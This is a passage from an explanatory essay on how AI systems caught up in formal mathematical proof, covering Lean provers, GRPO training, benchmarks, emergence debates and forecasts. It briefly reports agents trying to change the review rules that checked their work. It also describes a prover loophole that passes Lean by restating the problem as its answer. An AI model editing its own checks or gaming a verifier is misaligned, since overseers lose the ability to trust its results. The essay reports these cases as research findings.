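That described a prover that gets only a yes or no for the whole proof well, but it overstated the limits of proof assistants. The experiment with Goedel-Prover-V2 showed that Lean's error messages were useful. Seed-Prover's lemmas also provided a kind of partial credit, because any lemmas proved in a failed attempt could be built on later. Asperti and colleagues had themselves suggested consulting outside tools at key milestones instead of after every step. Programs did have an advantage, but proofs were brittle partly because of how developers used the checker.

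### How long a development can get

By 2026, contest problems were too short to test the limits of the best systems. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent proved every problem in miniF2F with one attempt each. The harder test was to formalise whole research papers and textbooks.

A single agent could still fail at this. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Harmonic's Aristotle two recent papers about Erdős problems, and it failed on both after tens of hours. They report that in such long projects an agent may change a definition and break distant proofs that depend on it, or misstate a lemma and then spend hours proving results that no longer bear on the theorem. The formula pⁿ leaves out these errors, since one bad definition can spoil hundreds of otherwise correct steps.

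Their own system divides the work among four kinds of agent. One writes an outline of the whole paper in Lean, and another checks that the main statements match the intended theorems but cannot edit the statements. Worker agents then prove one lemma each, starting with lemmas that don't depend on unproved ones, and a fourth kind of agent repairs faults in the outline. The system completed all seven target theorems from the two papers and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in the process.

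Much larger projects also relied on small tasks. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 Claude agents to formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. The result had 130,000 lines and 5,900 theorems, definitions and other declarations, so there were about five agents per declaration. As a safeguard, *Beyond the Library* (2026) first proves that a set of lemmas would be enough to establish the theorem, and only then tries to prove the lemmas. Its system produced machine-checked proofs from seven research papers and found a gap in a published one.

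Context was still a problem for individual proofs. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) tested provers on theorems from seven Lean projects. In most projects, they failed more often when a theorem came with more surrounding code. In the project with the longest files, most theorems with over 40,000 characters of context went unproved. Such theorems also tend to be more complex, so length may not be the only cause.

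Longer projects needed continual supervision, though not always by people. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that, during months of autonomous work, the researchers had to update their review rules as agents found new ways to fail, and had to stop the agents from changing those rules. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that experts spent about six person-months on a single textbook and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

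A formalization can also pass every check and still be hard to extend. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an expert review of one largely machine-written project. The agent had focused on getting the next proof to compile, and its definitions were often awkward for others to use.

None of these problems put a fixed limit on the length of a proof. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude finished only after its agents had a shared record of the project, has 13 million lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 has 17 million.

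## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

The agents that completed these huge developments ran on reasoning models, which are the strongest candidate for a single advance behind the catch-up. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of working, often thousands of words, before it answers. It gets much better at this through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made the approach famous.

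The check covers only the final answer, so nobody has to write out or mark the working. If trying a small case first tends to lead to right answers, training makes the model try small cases more often. Published proofs leave out such steps, as Gowers complained, but a reasoning model can learn them from working it generates itself.

### One training step

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model would do, and rewarded the model for beating the estimate. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

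Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts two. Each accepted proof earns a reward of 1, and each rejected one earns 0. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the average, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Every attempt then gets a score known as its advantage. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula:

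advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

An accepted proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two accepted attempts, including the reasoning before each proof, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six rejected ones. A larger advantage, positive or negative, changes the probabilities more. The method also limits how far one step can move the model. With a limit of 20%, a token in an accepted proof that started at a probability of 0.30 gets no further push once it reaches 0.36.

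The advantages depend on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Proofs accepted | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

If Lean rejects all eight proofs or accepts all eight, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the theorem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which used GRPO for formal proof, kept only the attempts whose reward differed from the average and updated the model after collecting enough of them.

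As with expert iteration, a model therefore has to be fairly good before this training works.

Developers can loosen this rule by changing the reward. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a failed attempt earned −1 whether or not the others succeeded, so training could still push the model away from it.

A model also learns more from each round of GRPO than from a round of expert iteration, which retrains it only on its successes. GRPO uses the failures too, and gives rare successes more weight than routine ones.

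### Kimina-Prover

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) applied this kind of training to Lean on a large scale. It started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model from Alibaba. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. The reward was still pass or fail, based on whether Lean accepted the proof, but the update formula differed from GRPO's and came from another reasoning model, Kimi k1.5.

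Kimina-Prover reasoned in a structured format, proposing and revising parts of the Lean proof as it went, rather than searching a tree of tactics. In April 2025 it set a record of 80.7% on miniF2F, with 8,192 attempts per problem. A later 72-billion-parameter version scored 84.0% with only 32 attempts per problem.

By October 2026 this had become the usual method. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically train a prover on proofs that Lean has accepted, then refine it with reinforcement learning based on whether Lean accepts its proofs.

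But Lean's verdict is an imperfect reward. If a problem asks for all real numbers x with x² = 4, and the prover must supply both the answer and the proof, it can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this because it is true, even though the prover hasn't solved the equation. Lin and colleagues closed this loophole by letting their prover propose its own answers only when the answer had to be a whole number or a decimal.

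### The Olympiad golds of 2025

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points. They wrote informal proofs within the contest's time limit, which AlphaProof had far exceeded a year earlier.

OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model without tools or internet access, and three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs. The company's researchers said they had not built a system specifically for the Olympiad. They credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. They also mentioned new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, but did not explain them.

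Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini Deep Think, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions. The company said that the model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on an answer, and that its training included reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. The model also had access to a collection of good solutions and some general tips for Olympiad problems, so its preparation was partly specific to the competition.

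Neither company said how much computation it used or exactly what it rewarded in training. The second omission matters more, because a program can easily compare a final number with the correct one but can't reliably tell whether a two-page informal proof is sound. The companies must either have found a way to reward good informal proofs or relied on reasoning skills that carried over from problems with checkable answers. So although the golds show how strong general reasoning models had become, it's still unclear whether training on checkable answers alone was enough.

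### General models against specialised provers

These general models were still poor at Lean in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Kimina-Prover on miniF2F. The leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) shows that specialised systems also led on PutnamBench at the start of 2026. GPT-5, with ten tool calls, solved 28 of the 672 problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 581, although Seed-Prover could use ten days of chip time per problem.

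*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compared general models with specialised provers at 32 attempts per problem. These are some of the results:

| Model | Kind | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 56.2% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | General | 76.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 77.9% | 5.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | Specialised | 88.1% | 6.7% |
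| LongCat-Flash-Prover, whole proofs | Specialised | 84.4% | 4.9% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, with feedback from Lean | Specialised | 90.2% | 10.4% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, with feedback and lemma outlines | Specialised | 93.9% | 28.9% |

Meituan's team concluded that skill in formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. On PutnamBench, their LongCat-Flash-Prover did much better than the general models only when it had feedback from Lean, and the table has no results for general models with that feedback. When it wrote whole proofs without feedback, it did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2.

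General models were already good at translating problems into Lean. Given eight attempts at each problem, Claude Opus 4.5 produced an acceptable translation for 93.5% of PutnamBench, compared with 85.9% for the best earlier open-weight model built for the task. LongCat-Flash-Prover reached 98.1% with feedback from Lean. These figures are less certain than the proof scores because a second language model judged whether each translation kept the original meaning.

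General models did much better at proving once developers ran them as agents. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connected Claude to Lean tools and solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Axiom's specialised prover also eventually solved all 12, according to de Moura. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of them in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Lean solutions were already online by then, but they had appeared seven months after the model's training data ended.

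The Rocq result helps explain why general models caught up. A specialised Lean prover has learned mostly Lean, so it is of little use in another proof assistant. A general model can apply its mathematical reasoning and programming skills in either, and it can use the error messages to correct its syntax. This fits the earlier results from the combinatorics of words, where a general model without help easily beat the specialised provers.

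#### Translating and verifying zlib

In February 2026 a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean. De Moura reports that the Lean version passed the test suite. The AI then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). He said that a year earlier nobody had thought this possible.

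The theorem doesn't establish everything users need from zlib, since a program that compressed and decompressed by returning its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean program does zlib's job comes from the tests, and the proof doesn't show whether the original C code has bugs. Still, the AI had to write a realistic program and then reason about all its possible inputs, which is very different from solving a short contest problem.

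In another of de Moura's examples, ten AI agents spent a weekend building a small programming language in Lean. They proved 52 theorems about it, including that five ways of optimising its programs don't change the results. De Moura wrote none of the roughly 7,400 lines.

#### Smaller open models

Specialised training could still make a model much cheaper. Mistral AI released Leanstral as an open-weight coding agent for Lean and tested it on contributions to Buzzard's Fermat project, which require new definitions as well as proofs. Emelia's *Leanstral by Mistral AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 39.6, but cost $1,650. Leanstral scored 31.9 with 16 attempts, for $290. With two attempts it scored 26.3 for $36, beating Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 23.7 for $549.

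The next version, Leanstral 1.5, solved every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 (87%) in PutnamBench, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. LongCat-Flash-Prover's best PutnamBench score was 41.5%, with up to 220 attempts per problem. Leanstral 1.5 is also smaller, with 119 billion parameters, 6.5 billion of them used for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*. LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion and uses about 27 billion per token.

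Such scores are hard to compare exactly, partly because developers count attempts differently. *OProver* (2026), which tests its prover against DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, counts a whole series of proofs and repairs as one attempt, and adds a separate comparison with equal budgets. Meituan's team counted calls to Lean towards the limit of 32. They also replaced problem statements they considered mistranslated, so their version of PutnamBench differed slightly from the official one.

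General and specialised models had also become harder to tell apart. Meituan trained its prover on conversation, coding and other general tasks as well as Lean, and Leanstral 1.5 belongs to a family of general models. By 2026 the best open provers were largely general reasoning models with extra training in Lean.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by comparing a model's results before and after training, both with one attempt per problem and with many.

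Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one would solve only A. Such training makes a model more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it could make a Lean prover worse, because Lean can check hundreds of attempts and only one has to be correct.

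In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

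With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school word problems that the models had solved. The original model solved 25 of these, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The pattern also held for code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

On a set of 2024 competition problems, the original model could solve nearly everything the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good reasoning more frequent but did not create new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

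They left open whether much longer training would change the result. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argued that it would. It reported that a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

#### The evidence from 2026

Chen and colleagues offered an explanation for the drop in scores at high numbers of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve it in 256. More training on that problem can't improve the model's score at 256 attempts, but it can make its solutions less varied, which hurts it on other problems. They trained a model with seven billion parameters for 20 passes through the same problems. On two difficult benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised the average single-attempt score only from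 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, since a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With 256 attempts, this model scored higher than the original on difficult benchmarks.

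They then developed a method that puts most of the training effort into such problems. The resulting model matched or slightly beat the original at 256 attempts on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The experiment shows that the loss of range can be avoided, but it is only weak evidence of large new abilities.

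The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its general training, and the model's scores rose whether it was given one attempt or 32. When the researchers first trained the model on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning made it more reliable but did not expand the range of problems it could solve. They suggest that the worked solutions had already taught the model what it would otherwise have discovered.

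Two papers from November 2026 support the view that training only makes models more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but lost 3.4 with 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a much smaller model through 13 stages of training on school word problems. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They argue that the model already had the knowledge, partly because its internal activity gave no clearer sign of reasoning mistakes after training than before. But the model solved slightly more problems with 256 attempts after training, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found when they allowed many attempts.

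Training can enable a model to prove theorems it could not prove before, even if it learns no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on problems a model can already solve makes its individual steps more accurate, which brings longer solutions within reach. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing an n-step proof is pⁿ. At 80% accuracy per step, it would almost certainly fail to complete a 50-step proof even in 256 attempts. At 95%, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

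*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar compromise, that training mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they can't show how much the largest models of 2026 gained from far more training.

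### Which parts were new

Every part of this approach existed before reasoning models. Researchers had used reinforcement learning of this general type since 1992. In 2020, Metamath checked proofs written by GPT-f, a pretrained language model. In 2022, "Draft, Sketch, and Prove" had models write informal reasoning before a formal proof. That same year, OpenAI's prover learned from its own successful proofs in Lean, but it still failed on most miniF2F problems.

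Results from later provers suggest that several parts mattered. Wang and colleagues' prover, which started from a much stronger pretrained model, far outscored OpenAI's 2022 prover with much less additional training. Written reasoning improved DeepSeek-Prover-V2's scores, and feedback from Lean improved LongCat-Flash-Prover's. Although these gains come from different systems, they make it unlikely that any one part accounts for most of the improvement.

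Pretraining, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning also depended on one another. With GRPO and eight attempts per theorem, a model that proves a theorem in 0.01% of attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of getting something to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 8%, and at 10% it is 57%. Better pretraining and longer reasoning both raise the success rate, and training on the resulting proofs raises it further. Reinforcement learning could therefore seem to start working suddenly, even though the underlying models had been improving for years.

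## Whether the rise was gradual

The pace at which AI caught up doesn't prove whether the catch-up had one cause or many, though people often treat the two questions as the same. A single idea can take years to spread while developers learn to use it, and scores then rise smoothly. Many small improvements can also build up with little visible effect until together they let a system succeed where it used to fail, and its score then jumps.

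### Years ahead of the trend

Calling progress sudden requires an earlier trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what the past trend would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year when it reached 600, and then rose to 800 over the next five years. At the old rate, the extra 200 would have taken 100 years, so the result arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counts ten years or more as substantial.

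It examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. But the best chess program's rating never jumped ahead of its trend by ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't either in 2012 with AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, so an idea can be influential without causing a large discontinuity in the scores.

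On miniF2F, the best scores rose from 29.2% in August 2021 to 36.6% in February 2022, or about 15 percentage points a year. Extending that line to April 2025 gives about 83%, close to the record of 80.7% that Kimina-Prover set that month. The close match is partly luck, because two scores that are six months apart and used different numbers of attempts are a weak basis for a trend. miniF2F also could not have shown a discontinuity as large as ten years of progress, because at 15 points a year scores would go from 0% to 100% in less than seven years.

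Scores on PutnamBench rose much faster. In 2025 alone, they went from 49 problems solved to 581, out of more than 600, though part of that rise came from computing power.

Famous open problems were solved even more quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the Riemann proof was announced exactly six months after OpenAI's unit distance result. In between, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it was one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

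The definition doesn't work for problems like these, because there is usually no earlier rate of progress. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. For more than a century, mathematicians could show only that each zero was less than 1/2 away from that line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, the night before he heard about the proof, he pointed out that AI had already reduced the limit to 3/8. The proof reduced it to 0. Because the earlier rate of improvement on this measure was zero, any improvement would count as infinitely early. But the 3/8 result shows that AI had made partial progress before the full proof.

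### How a smooth gain can look sudden

Lean gives no credit for a proof that is almost right, and this can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough. Suppose a prover's errors are independent and its error rate halves every year. Its chance of completing a proof without an error then changes as follows:

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on 5-step proofs | Success on 50-step proofs |
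|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 8 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 82% | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% | 36% |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 98% | 78% |

Someone who tested this prover only on 50-step proofs would see almost no success for two years, then a rapid rise. On five-step proofs, the same prover would seem fairly good from the start.

Researchers have long argued about this effect in language models generally. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score creates most of these jumps in ability.

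Researchers tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When every digit of a long answer had to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When the researchers instead measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, digit by digit, performance improved smoothly. They also added more test questions and found that even the small models sometimes got the whole answer right, but too rarely for the original, shorter tests to detect.

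The same limit applies to formal proof. The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems, so the lowest nonzero score is about 0.4%. If a prover has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving each problem, it will usually score zero, and a later version with ten times that chance will seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under two scores, both of which give an answer either full credit or none. In one family of Google models, the jumps disappeared under a score that accounted for the probability the model gave each option.

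Wei objects in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. Mathematicians have an even better reason to insist on a completely correct answer. Scoring proofs by their share of correct lines would have rated some of AlphaProof Nexus's failed proofs as nearly perfect, even though the one missing lemma merely restated the theorem.

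Wei also argues that a smooth score matters most if it helps people predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise, and saw no substantial evidence that it did. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly criticizes the mirage paper for not explaining how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

Some jumps also remain under finer scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defends several of them and criticises the probability-based score that had made others disappear. That score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that always spreads its probability evenly scores better than one that always puts it all on the first option. By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of score explains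 some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, and inside models during a single training run.

Both sides are partly right about formal proof. A prover that goes from completing 1% of long proofs to 60% has become useful, even if its error rate fell smoothly. But the rise in its score can't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

A smooth rise in scores can also be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, recommends separating problems by difficulty before deciding whether an ability appeared suddenly. If models had learned to solve each type of miniF2F problem abruptly but in different years, the average score would still have risen steadily, much as it did.

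### The forecasts of an Olympiad gold

Forecasts offer another test, because they show how people saw the trend before they knew the outcome. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts of an Olympiad gold in November 2021, while looking for a prediction about AI on which they clearly disagreed. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and put the chance of gold at 8%. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

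When Christiano published the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he also set out how losing would change his views:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly, would rise from about 30% to 50%.
- He would conclude that the future was harder to predict than he had thought, and that his forecasts had been too confident.

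A silver or bronze would not change any of this, because he thought those much more likely, at about 20%. He also said that the outcome would reveal little about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He said the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The two men's forecasts were too close for the result to be strong evidence for either man's view of AI. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so a gold would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. No gold would shift the odds towards Christiano's view by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano added that even the doubling might be too much, because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

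Christiano lost the bet when AI systems won gold in July 2025. But Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or higher, and at 16%, gold would also have been the less likely outcome.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up better. Under a rule he had set in advance, the hardest problem was usually the sixth, but it was the third if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was the sixth, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's solved it.

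#### How much the gold showed

The 2025 contest was also unusually favourable to AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, which run from 5 (easiest) to 50 (hardest). The five problems that the systems solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, which Chen had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000.

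AI systems could already solve problems like the first five. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. An ordinary public version of Gemini solved the 25-rated problem from the 2025 contest with the best of four answers, and came close on the two rated 15. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

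Epoch AI therefore saw the gold mainly as a gain in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem, and five proofs without gaps were exactly enough for gold that year. A model with a 70% chance of solving each of five problems solves all five only 17% of the time, while a model with a 95% chance does so 77% of the time. So a moderate gain in reliability could have made the difference between silver and gold.

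Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck. In the discussion below his post, he wrote that an AI would have four chances at gold and that one of the four contests would probably have fairly easy problems. That was one reason he gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold but only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. The medal surprised him, but it was a smaller advance on what AI could do in 2024 than it appeared.

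### The MATH benchmark

Progress on MATH, a collection of contest problems marked automatically by final answer, was a clearer surprise. In August 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created the benchmark, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four Junes. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. They had predicted a score of just over 50% for 2025, about three years later.

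Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a bad job, but he had thought even their prediction for 2025 surprisingly high. He had also paid for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026. And the original forecasters overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

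But the size of the surprise depended on timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecast resolved. If Google had waited one more day, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best score on MATH by June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast. He thought several improvements had contributed, including a larger and better-trained model and training on solutions written out step by step. Published scores on MATH therefore jumped once, in June 2022, and then rose at a rate that people could predict once they knew about the jump. MATH doesn't test proofs, but its scores show that one large surprise need not be followed by others.

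### The Riemann hypothesis in the forecasts

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were much further off. Metaculus, a forecasting site, combines its users' predictions into a central estimate of the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached about 2035 just before the proof in November. Many users don't update old predictions, so he thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. In October Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

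These estimates were the middle of a wide range. Seventeen forecasters on a related Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), gave a median of December 2035 for an AI to solve a Millennium problem by itself and have the proof published in a journal, but they also gave a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

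In late 2025, on another Metaculus question, 21 forecasters gave a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Later estimates moved to the 2040s and then to 2035 before the proof appeared. These estimates came from different questions and often from few people, but large revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters were reacting too little to each new result. After the proof, some may have reacted too much. Within about a week, a betting market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called that an overreaction, although he thought the original 5% had been too low.

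A forecast of when AI will solve an open problem depends on two guesses, how fast AI will improve and how hard the problem is, so a surprisingly early solution doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up. Häggström discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. If so, a model that improved at a steady rate could have solved it decades before the forecast date. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, accepted the point but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier than expected.

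Surprise is also weak evidence of a jump when the earlier trend was unclear. AI Impacts (2019) notes that many of the discontinuities it found were ahead of the best-guess trend but shouldn't have surprised anyone, because the data left the trend so uncertain. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, since before the autumn of 2026 forecasters had almost no AI results on problems of that difficulty.

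### Which problems companies try and announce

The public record also depends on what AI companies choose to attempt and publish. Tao complains that they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the cost. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to tell whether a model got better or a company tried more problems.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving any given open problem. If a company tries ten problems, the model will almost certainly solve none. If it tries 4,000, the model has a 98% chance of solving at least one, and will solve four on average. If the company announces only its successes, the public would think the model had suddenly become able to solve open problems, even though it hadn't changed.

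OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted for its largest release, a set of 722 AI-written papers published in October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group settles one problem, the success rate was about 9%, which is far too high to explain by the number of attempts alone. But publishing all the papers on one day may have made the progress look more sudden than it was.

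Selection affects some results much less. Everyone at the Olympiad faces the same six new problems on fixed dates, and First Proof chose its own problems and reported the failures. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a lucky choice. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that earlier successes could have come from AI solving famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming the problem in advance rules out choosing the test after seeing the result, but it doesn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many other famous problems the same models had tried and failed to solve.

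## One missing ingredient or many accumulated heuristics

The pace of the catch-up doesn't show what the models had to acquire. They may have needed many heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often suggest a useful step but don't guarantee one. On this view, a prover improves by collecting more of them, as a student does. Or the models may have needed a single general method, such as learning from enough data, that makes handwritten rules unnecessary. Researchers argued about this for decades before anyone had a strong prover.

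### Rules of thumb and the programs that used them

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya listed questions for people stuck on a problem, such as whether they know a related problem, can solve a special case, or can draw a figure.

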